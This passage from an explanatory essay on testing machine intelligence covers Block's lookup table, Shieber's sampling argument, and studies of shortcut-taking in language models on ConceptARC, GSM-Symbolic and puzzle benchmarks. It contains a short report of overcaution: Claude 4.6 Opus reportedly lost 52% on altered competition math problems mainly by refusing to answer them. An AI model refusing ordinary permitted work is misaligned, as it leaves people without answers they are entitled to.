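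One objection is that the programmers must know the test's length in advance, so an examiner could defeat them by choosing it at random. Block replies that people have limits too, and nobody could pass a 500-year test. A critic might say that people could go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. Block accepts that this is probably true, but points out that the critic is now describing inner mechanisms, which a behaviourist may not do. He also argues that the example doesn't depend on typed conversation. Eyes and ears can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a finite time, so programmers could in principle catalogue responses for a whole robot.

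### Why the machine is supposed to be stupid

The fourth premise is the one most worth questioning. Block's first reason for it is that the programmers came up with the machine's replies. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. Block does not say this of every program. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, he argues, the intelligence would belong to the machine, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents. Chollet's complaint that developers can "buy" skill is similar.

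But authorship isn't essential. Block says in a footnote that a machine with the same tapes would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident. The trouble is that its information processing is extremely elementary. He says it lacks the "richness" intelligence needs, and wishes he could say more about what this richness is. Readers who don't already share his intuition about the machine may find this explanation rather thin. Block thinks he doesn't need a full account, since one can refute a definition of life that includes paper clips without knowing exactly what life is.

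Block also claims only that at least one kind of process disqualifies a system from being intelligent, which leaves room for many kinds that don't. He imagines Martians who behave as we do, trade with us and contribute to our journals, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent. His position fits well enough with Millière and Rathkopf's view that any sufficiently general process will do.

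The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects even the weaker conclusion. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, a behavioural definition could still work with a better description of the behaviour. One possible behavioural difference is that a machine with replies recorded last year cannot discuss this morning's news. Block had already answered this objection: a castaway who has heard nothing for 25 years is ignorant of current events but not unintelligent.

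Legg and Hutter, by contrast, accept the machine. They call the example worrisome and admit that it could be used to challenge their own measure and any other test based only on external behaviour. The challenge does apply to their measure, because total reward in each environment is limited, so a large enough finite table can get arbitrarily close to any agent's universal intelligence score. They don't mind, since such a table would still solve a huge range of problems.

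One could try to exclude the lookup table by requiring efficiency. The computer scientist David Dowe, for example, proposed that a machine should pass the Turing test only if it also had a compressed representation of the subject matter. Legg and Hutter think such conditions do not belong in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if nature unavoidably limits computing power, the definition need not mention the limit. If someone instead discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their position is consistent, but it makes "intelligent" mean roughly "effective everywhere", which no finite test can confirm.

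### Understanding and consciousness

People often discuss Block's machine together with the Chinese room from Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook for matching and copying symbols. The person receives Chinese characters, follows the rules, and sends out replies that a native speaker would find fluent. Searle holds that the person does not understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same program would not either.

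Block objects to a machine because its processing is trivial, and would withdraw the objection if the processing were rich enough. Searle objects to every program, however sophisticated, because a person could always carry out the rules by hand without understanding the conversation. Shieber notes that Block has argued against Searle on this point.

Whether a system is conscious is a separate question. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains that debates about thinking machines often confuse whether anybody could write a program that passes a strong Turing test with whether such a program should be credited with consciousness or personhood. Searle, he says, has made it clear that if his best friend turned out to be controlled by a microchip, he would conclude that the friend had never been a person. No test result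 could change the mind of someone who holds that view. A person can also think that a system reasons very well and feels nothing. Tests of reasoning are evidence about reasoning, and the rest of the dispute over Block's machine can proceed without settling whether the machine is conscious.

### The table would not fit in the universe

The most popular reply to Block is that his machine is absurdly large. Language models handle text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 possible tokens and a conversation of 100 tokens (about 75 English words), the number of possible conversations is

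50,000^100 ≈ 10^470.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A table with one entry per atom would run out after 17 tokens.

Most of those 10^470 sequences are gibberish, but the number of likely English texts is still far too large. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word, which gives about 2^375, or 10^113, likely texts of 75 words. For an hour-long test, Block estimates that the table would have 10^1500 strings, assuming there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and the test uses 100 of them.

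Shieber used this to calculate how long a test needs to be. He took a generous upper limit of 10^200 bits for the storage capacity of the universe, although more recent physics suggests about 10^120. Because the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, it would fill even 10^200 bits after about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. If that limit were too low by 1,000 orders of magnitude, the test would still need only about 800 words.

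So a physical system that could converse sensibly for a few minutes on any subject would have to compress, working out its replies from something far smaller than a list of them.

However, an examiner sees only a few of the possible conversations, and a small table could hold the replies to those. Shieber addresses this with an idea from computer science called an *interactive proof*, in which a questioner makes random choices and becomes convinced of a claim with a small, known probability of error. In his analogy, if 75 of 100 darts thrown at random at a black dartboard land in a red region, that region probably covers more than half the board.

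Similarly, suppose a system can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations. If the examiner draws k conversations at random, the probability that the system replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of them is below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A system that does this well can almost certainly handle at least half of all conversations, and even half of Block's table would not fit in the universe.

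### What the size reply establishes

Block answered the size reply by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible, because a single conceivable counterexample refutes a claim about what intelligence *is*, whether or not anyone could build it. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes might fit inside something the size of a human head. Shieber says physics rules this out, because the limit on information holds however finely matter divides.

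Some critics change the definition so that a system must reply sensibly *without* exponentially growing resources. Block's other answer is that these critics have added a condition on what happens inside the system, and so have conceded that process matters. Shieber responds that an examiner can check this condition from outside, since passing a long enough test, together with some very weak assumptions about physics, shows that the system isn't a lookup table. Block is right about the definition, but someone deciding what to conclude from a test needs evidence, and Shieber is right that the test can provide it. Shieber adds that he has defeated only Block's argument, and that another argument against the Turing test might succeed.

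It is harder to say what compression implies about a system. Aaronson describes a reply that many critics made to Searle. They argued that if a compact, efficient program passed the Turing test, we could explain its success only by supposing that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. The argument would mean that of two programs with identical behaviour, one had a mind and the other did not, because they differed in efficiency.

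Aaronson uses the table for a more modest purpose, against the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that computers cannot do what human mathematicians do. A finite table could pass any test of limited length, so passing is not impossible in principle for a computer. Skeptics have to argue instead that it would take too much time or memory, and Aaronson sees little hope of proving that with current mathematics.

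Block also thought that an efficient system could lack intelligence. He imagined a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It could do this for years without exponential growth, yet he was inclined to say that it only mimicked thinking. According to Shieber, Block later said that this claim went too far.

### Short rules that pass

The size argument is strongest for unrestricted conversation, but most tests would need a far smaller table. A table of every sum of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries and fits easily on a phone, and a table for a benchmark with 1,000 published questions needs only 1,000 entries.

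Even for open conversation, the argument rules out only the full table. A system that compresses has picked up some regularity, but that regularity may hold only for cases like those in the test. Clever Hans answered without a table, and the network that sorted stars from moons used a very short rule about location. Block suggested a hybrid machine that combines a relatively small number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. It might do as well as most people, since they misread questions, get bored and ramble. Such tricks only postpone the point at which the machine becomes impossibly large, but that may be enough for a test of limited length.

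Suppose a calendar program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. This is correct from 1901 to 2099, so the program would pass any test on the years people usually ask about. It fails for 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The faulty rule is also shorter than the correct one, so someone who took compactness as a sign of real ability would prefer the wrong program.

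Shieber's sampling argument helps here only if the examiner draws conversations uniformly and independently from the whole range of possibilities. Real examiners ask what occurs to them, or what they have written down. But Shieber points out that a judge who chooses each question based on earlier answers may find errors much faster than random sampling would.

Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which a questioner sticks to topics that the program is known to handle. The transcript looks just like one from an honest test, so it can convince only readers who know how the questions were chosen. Published benchmark scores have a similar weakness, because outsiders usually have to trust the developers about whether the system had already been exposed to the questions.

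### How much a perfect record proves

Random sampling does put a number on how reliable a system is, within limits. Suppose that a system fails on a share p of some pool of cases, and that an examiner draws n cases from the pool independently and at random. The probability that it passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for p:

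p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 passes and no failures, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000, the bound is about 0.1%. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were any higher than the bound, a perfect record this long would occur less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on the starting probabilities, so it need not be 95%.

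Even with this bound, a widely used system could fail often. After 1,000 straight passes, a failure rate of 0.3% is still just about plausible. At a million uses a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day.

The bound also applies only to the pool from which the examiner drew the cases. Here is how the faulty leap-year rule does on three pools:

| Pool of years | Share the rule gets wrong | Chance of 300 passes in a row |
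|---|---|---|
| 1901 to 2099 | 0% | 100% |
| 2001 to 2400 | 0.75% | about 10% |
| 2100, 2200, 2300 and 2400 | 75% | practically zero |

Three hundred passes on the first pool justify the claim that the program fails on less than 1% of that pool, and the claim is true. But on the last pool the program fails three times out of four. Testing more years from the first pool would lower the bound on its failure rate for that pool but provide no information about 2100. To expect the program to succeed on years like 2100, an examiner would need to test such years or know something about the rule.

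### Ngo's exchange about definitions

If knowing the rule is so useful, perhaps the definition of intelligence should require it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed this with a critic online, after writing a report that lightly reworded Legg and Hutter's definition. Ngo specified "cognitive" tasks so that an agent with a stronger body would not count as more intelligent.

The critic thought that people usually use "intelligence" to mean a cluster of traits, such as pattern recognition and working memory, that tend to go together. A child with these traits may still do badly on a pattern puzzle for lack of interest. The critic became less sure of this objection after learning that Legg and Hutter build the goal into the environment. The critic also objected that a behavioural definition guarantees that intelligence helps an agent on the whole, and would have preferred to find out whether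 it does. An agent that can prove it is rather dim may sometimes do better because others trust it. It seems strange to call this agent smarter, on some deeper level, than a cleverer one that nobody trusts.

Ngo liked this example and agreed that a good definition based on cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be better than a behavioural one. He thought starting with behaviour had made sense when people were more reluctant to talk about AGI, but that researchers could now do better. They still disagreed about why a process-based definition would be better. The critic cared mainly about cases in which the two kinds of definition would rank agents differently, while Ngo expected a process-based definition to be more useful for thinking about AGI even if the rankings were identical.

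Ngo's reason is stronger than it may look, because knowing that an agent plans gives some idea of what it will do in an unfamiliar situation, whereas rankings summarise what agents have already achieved. But neither of them produced the definition they wanted. Block had the same difficulty with "richness". Until someone specifies which processes count as intelligent, examiners will keep judging intelligence by behaviour.

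### Judging machines as we judge people

Some researchers think that behaviour is enough to show intelligence, because we ask for nothing more from one another. In a Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as calling this conclusion "straightforward" once one makes fair comparisons and avoids bias in favour of humans.

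According to an account by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, Chen and colleagues consider increasingly demanding levels of evidence rather than one decisive test, as people do when they assess each other. The first level is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which would be unfair to demand because few humans achieve them. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading language models had already reached the first two levels.

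This argument is fairly strong. We never inspect a colleague's brain before deciding that they can reason, and Block himself would accept his Martians as intelligent after enough trade and conversation. If a machine does everything we would take as proof of intelligence in a person, anyone who won't call it intelligent should be able to explain why.

Block replies that we do sometimes look behind a person's behaviour. He describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, then plays the second's answer against the first. When we learn this, we stop thinking that Jones is a genius, although every move he made was excellent. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once in the same way, by relaying each judge's messages to the other.

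We also know a lot about people before they say anything. Aaronson remarks that people judge one another to be conscious after a few seconds. A few seconds of talk is enough only because we already know that the speaker is a human being who learned to talk much as we did. In Bayesian terms, the prior is very high. Legg and Hutter object to giving machines human IQ tests for a similar reason. The same score can therefore be good evidence about a person and weaker evidence about a machine, even if the examiner is unprejudiced.

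The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from general intelligence to AGI, but objects more strongly to the question itself. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes three views of what language models have done: that they have passed the Turing test and show signs of intelligence, that they have passed but are not intelligent, and that they have not passed.

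The philosopher James Moor suggested in the 1970s that we should treat a pass as evidence, and intelligence as the best explanation of it. His critic Douglas Stalker thought a better explanation was that the machine was following a computational procedure. Shieber, who recounts the exchange, doubts that anyone could rank "it is intelligent" against "it is looking up the replies in a table" without assuming the answer. This seems too pessimistic for real systems, since the rival explanations are usually more specific and predict different mistakes. Pfungst, for example, could test Hans with a sum that the questioner could not do, without first deciding what thinking was.

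## Experiments that change the test to expose shortcuts

Pfungst exposed Hans by varying whether the questioner knew the answer, which would not matter to a horse that could add. Researchers now test language models in much the same way. They change a feature that the intended rule ignores, such as the colours in a puzzle or the names in a word problem, and see whether the model still succeeds. They can also ask the model to state its rule, which Pfungst could not do with Hans.

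A change of this kind is useful if it lowers a shortcut-taker's chance of passing without changing a genuine solver's. In the earlier example of training aimed at a test, a shortcut-taker passed with probability 0.8 and a genuine solver with probability 0.9, so a pass was weak evidence of genuine ability. If the change cuts the 0.8 to 0.1, a pass multiplies the odds of genuine ability by nine. But a change can also make the question harder for someone who uses the intended rule, and the lower scores can then be mistaken for evidence of a shortcut. Most arguments about these experiments are over whether the change made the question harder in this way.

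### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models for both the solved grid and the rule behind it. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid tasks in the format of Chollet's ARC. Mitchell, a co-author of the study, built ConceptARC with two colleagues in 2023. It covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle. The designers meant the puzzles to be fairly easy for people.

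The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all 2025 *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. They received each grid as rows of digits in the text version, with each digit standing for one of the ten colours, and as a picture in the image version. In some runs, they could also write and run Python code. The human scores came from the 2023 study, whose online participants saw images and also had to explain their rules.

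Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand. An *intended* rule captured the idea the designers had in mind. An *unintended* rule fitted every example pair, but through some other pattern. An *incorrect* rule did not fit the examples. This grading takes some judgement, but four annotators separately graded a sample of 192 rules and agreed with one another about 85% of the time.

In one task, the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. A human participant gave that rule, and so did o3. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. Gemini's rule was very similar, and both models gave the right answer. Some invented rows show how this can happen:

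| Row | Middle colour | Answer from Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 3 7 3 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 2 8 | 2 | 5 |

The last row is the middle row with two colours swapped. The swap makes no difference to someone who looks for the middle cell, but Claude's rule now gives the wrong colour because it treats the digits as quantities, when they were supposed to be arbitrary labels.

Other shortcuts did not involve digits. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, which happened to be true in the examples. In another task, the only plausible outputs were a line along the top or a line down the right side, so a rule that narrowed the output to these two would be right about half the time. Beger and colleagues do not call unintended rules wrong, since they fit the examples, but they object to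 treating the resulting scores as a measure of humanlike abstraction.

### How often right answers came with the wrong rule

When o3 was given the tasks as text and could not write code, it solved 77.1% of them, compared with 73.0% for people. However, about 32% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. In the runs that Beger and colleagues used for their main comparison of rules, the models could write code. There o3 solved 75.6% of the tasks, and about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

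| Model (with code) | Text: tasks solved | Text: right answers with an unintended or incorrect rule | Images: tasks solved | Images: intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 28% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the tasks were presented as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so their scores understated how often they found the rule. They misjudged grid sizes, put objects slightly out of place and mixed up colours. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in about half of o3's image answers and three-quarters of Gemini's. The models used code to analyse the images, and without it o3 solved only 5.6% of the tasks.

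The two kinds of error can partly cancel out. On about 20% of the image tasks, o3 got both the intended rule and the right grid. On another 20% it got the rule but the wrong grid, and on about 9% it got the right grid without the intended rule. About nine percentage points of its 29.2% score therefore arguably should not count, and about 20 points are arguably missing from it.

The models also lost some points because of formatting errors. Claude's text score without code rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if one accepts correct grids with stray brackets or commas.

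### Limits of the ConceptARC comparison

The gap between o3's 27% and people's 7% is uncertain because the human data are incomplete. The 2023 researchers collected no rules for wrong answers, and for about 19% of right answers the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used an unintended or incorrect rule in all of those cases, the human share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, and excluding those cases gives a human share of about 9%, but the true gap could still be much smaller than 20 points.

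Each model also attempted each task only once in the main experiment. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test grids three times, the overall rates hardly changed, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times on only about 55% of the grids. The finding that o3 took shortcuts on roughly a quarter of the tasks it solved is therefore more reliable than a claim that it takes one on any particular task. Across all its text runs, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the tasks, which suggests that it often had the right concept available but did not reliably use it.

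A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer. The researchers found that the rule matched the grid that came with it in more than 90% of cases for every model. But a model could still find an answer in one way and then write a different rule that fits it, as people sometimes do when they explain themselves.

Beger and colleagues did not collect rules from newer models, but the difficulty with images may well persist. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, accuracy on counting questions ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% across models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, even though overall accuracy had been rising.

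For text, Beger and colleagues ran a preliminary check on a later model, GPT-5.2, with the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 (the current name for the original ARC) and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as a question mark for 1, which leaves every puzzle the same. They ran each version twice:

| Tasks | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
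| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

They conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits through training on ARC tasks, so its usual score overstates how well it would do on puzzles in an unfamiliar form. This is plausible, but rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. Changing which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because it would break patterns that depend on the usual assignment while keeping the familiar appearance.

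### Correct definitions and incorrect uses

Another approach is to test whether a model can apply a rule that it can state. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) did this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, whose title refers to villages that were only façades. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and then to apply them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not.

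The study first explains why short exams work for people. There are many possible ways to misunderstand a concept, but people misunderstand it in only a few of them. A pupil who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can discover the mistake with one question.

Mancoridis and colleagues formalise this. An *interpretation* f is a function that labels every relevant string, such as a poem, as a valid or invalid case of the concept. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that someone with an interpretation in F_h can answer all correctly only if that interpretation is f*. If the models' interpretations also all belong to F_h, the keystone is a valid test for them too. Otherwise, a model can answer every keystone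 question correctly and still have the concept wrong.

Suppose, for example, that people hold only three views of what a haiku is: a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, one with lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any poem of three lines. A teacher can then test whether someone understands haiku by asking if a particular 5-8-5 poem is one, since only someone with the correct view will answer no. A machine that counted syllables correctly but also rejected every poem containing the letter z would also answer no and pass, because no teacher would think to ask about the letter z.

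The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed on 40% of requests to write an example of it and 40% of requests to edit an example so that it did or did not qualify. When judging whether a given example qualified, the models were wrong about 27% of the time, which Mancoridis and colleagues report as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

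The weak point is the assumption that a definition is a keystone for people. Students often recite a definition and then fail to apply it, like Bob, who learned his history chapter by rote. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge something like this, and in a simulation they also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with understanding a concept. This improved performance on further questions only modestly. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they did not measure how people do on the same tasks. Their theory also makes no allowance for slips. A person who understands sonnets can miscount a line, but under the strict definition a single wrong answer from a model counts as a potemkin.

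They also checked whether models were consistent by having each one produce an example and later judge it. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2% of the time. In a more general test, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had got right, answered them and marked its answers. Claude 3.5, one of the least consistent models in the first test, did best of nine models in this one, while o3-mini did worse than average. The two tests therefore probably don't measure the same defect.

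### School mathematics with different numbers

Probably the best-known experiment of this type is *GSM-Symbolic*, published in 2024 by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, into templates with names and numbers that they could change. A problem about 12 boxes of eight pencils needs the same reasoning as one about 15 boxes of six, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both. Scores fell on the changed problems, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning. They also found that adding a single clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%, as *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) recounts.

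Later researchers found the effect of new names and numbers less general than this conclusion implied. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluates 20 models and reports a significant effect in only eight. It also points out that the numbers in the new versions tended to be larger. The change was meant to be irrelevant to the intended method, but it made the arithmetic harder. A model that gets a larger multiplication wrong has not obviously failed to reason about the problem.

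If arithmetic errors explained the whole drop, letting models run code should remove it, since a computer multiplies large numbers as reliably as small ones. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compares step-by-step reasoning with running code on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. Reasoning without code held up slightly better, but the differences were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that something besides arithmetic errors contributed to the drop.

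Newer models have mostly done better. Every model in *MathRobust-LV* (2025) still lost some accuracy on GSM-Symbolic. By August 2026, in tests on the same 100 problems, only GPT-4o mini, a small and by then old model, collapsed when the researchers added distracting material. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 alterations to harder problems from a mathematics competition for school students. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Models with publicly released weights lost far more, and some fell to zero on particular alterations.

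Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% in the same experiment, mainly because it refused to answer many of the altered questions. A researcher who looked only at the score might have concluded that the model could not do the mathematics.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Experiments can also make a problem bigger instead of changing its details. A general method for solving a small puzzle also works on a larger one, whereas memorised solutions only cover the sizes that were memorised. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river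 in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at around seven or eight disks. Near the same point, the models began to write less working, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the solution algorithm, so that they only had to follow it, made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed generalisable reasoning.

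Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, had two main complaints:

- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and scored the models as failing them.
- A complete list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi is too long for a model to write out. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were right, though by Lawsen's own account there were too few trials for firm statistics.

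The complaint about River Crossing was correct, and in a revised version of their paper Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They noted that the models had mostly begun to fail at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves. They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The length of the solution does not explain the failures at eight disks. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so 255 moves need about 2,550, and the models could write up to 64,000. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, and quotes an output that did so. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake in an eight-disk puzzle usually came at around move 40, and stopping early would not cause a wrong move.

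The results don't fit well with the idea that the models knew the method but slipped at a constant rate. A model that made a mistake on one move in 40 would almost never complete the 255 moves for eight disks, since 0.975^255 is about 0.002. But it would also complete the 31 moves for five disks only about 46% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks. The models must have become less accurate on each move as the puzzle grew.

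Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still had trouble at around eight disks. In River Crossing, they used only puzzles that have a solution. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty because a larger boat allows many more ways to succeed.

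Lawsen's short program is weaker evidence than it may seem. Shojaee and colleagues point out that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so a model could write one from memory. They compare letting a model use tools to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. But a person who can explain how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and then loses track after 40 moves still understands the puzzle. The failures show that these models could not carry out a long procedure accurately. Whether that is a failure of reasoning depends on how one defines reasoning, which neither side had done in advance. All the models in the dispute were from 2025 or earlier, so the number of disks at which they failed is now mainly of historical interest.

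### Easy questions that a model must always get right

Models that can now help advance famous problems in mathematics still fail some questions that most people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, collects 544 such questions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, made up of an original and three close variants.

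The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a lenient rule that allowed four attempts, they reached 100%. But when Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer correctly across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%. The best of them scored 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names it as GPT-6.2 Astra. For some of the other models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores was up to 80 percentage points.

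Some of the fall from 97% to 86% would be expected even if the model's errors were random, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time. Inconsistency is also a different fault from using a shortcut, since a fixed rule that ignores part of the question should fail on the same variants every time. The strict score is still more useful to someone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised.

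The percentages do not show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the exam over-represents known weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. They did this to avoid questions that every model can answer. The exam is better evidence of what kind of question causes trouble. Questions that depend on seeing accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text questions.

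### Whether people find the same things hard

Some evidence, by contrast, suggests that models go wrong much as people do. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, September 2026) compared 120 people with eight models on 160 questions about the best explanation for an event. In one question, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone.

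People got 78.8% of the answers right overall. They scored 84.6% on the questions that at least three-quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% on those that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong. The models also tended to write more working on questions that people took longer to answer. After allowing for question length, the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.55, and the only non-reasoning model had the lowest.

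Arthur argues that memorisation cannot easily explain this, because a model that had memorised the answers would do well on nearly everything. That is a good argument against memorised answers, but it doesn't exclude other shortcuts. People did no better than guessing on the questions that most models failed, so some of those questions may have a doubtful official answer, which would lead any sensible test-taker to be marked wrong. Arthur does not claim that models and people use the same mechanism, and mentions critics who doubt that they do. These critics also doubt that the length of a model's working measures effort.

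On ConceptARC, Beger and colleagues found no significant correlation between how hard each concept was for people and how hard it was for models. People solved 89% of the tasks about cleaning up a noisy picture, while o3, using text and code, solved 47%. On counting tasks, people solved 61% and o3 solved 80%. With only 16 concepts, the analysis could have missed a weak correlation, but the differences on these two concepts are large and in opposite directions.

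People use shortcuts too, and we don't conclude from this that they cannot reason. Some participants in the 2023 study gave unintended rules for tasks they had solved. A defender of the models could argue that the models only do this more often. Beger and colleagues have some evidence that the shortcuts also differ in kind. When people gave an unintended rule, they usually still wrote about objects and shapes, whereas the models mentioned these much less in their unintended rules than in their intended ones. Mancoridis and colleagues would add that misunderstandings need not undermine an exam if its examiners know to look for them.

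Neither reply settles the matter, because the people in the ConceptARC study saw pictures and the models' best results came from digits. Someone who had to find the middle colour in rows of numbers might well compare the numbers. Beger and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that it does not justify the claim they are criticising, that a high score on the digit version shows humanlike abstraction. Nobody has yet tested people on the digits, which would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

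## What is found inside systems that answer correctly

Changing a test can expose a shortcut only if the experimenter thinks of the right change. If researchers could see which rule a system follows, they would not have to guess where it might fail. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such rules inside neural networks.

A network consists of layers of simple units called *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable *weights*, adds up the results and passes on a number, its *activation*. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right, but nobody chooses the method the network ends up using, so researchers have to work it out afterwards.

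### Two ways to add on a clock

Some of the most complete explanations are of networks that do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 6 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 numbers, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got those sums right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect of a system that had memorised its answers. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 rounds of training. Researchers call this late generalisation *grokking*.

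Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights. On an ordinary clock, it would add 8 and 6 like this:

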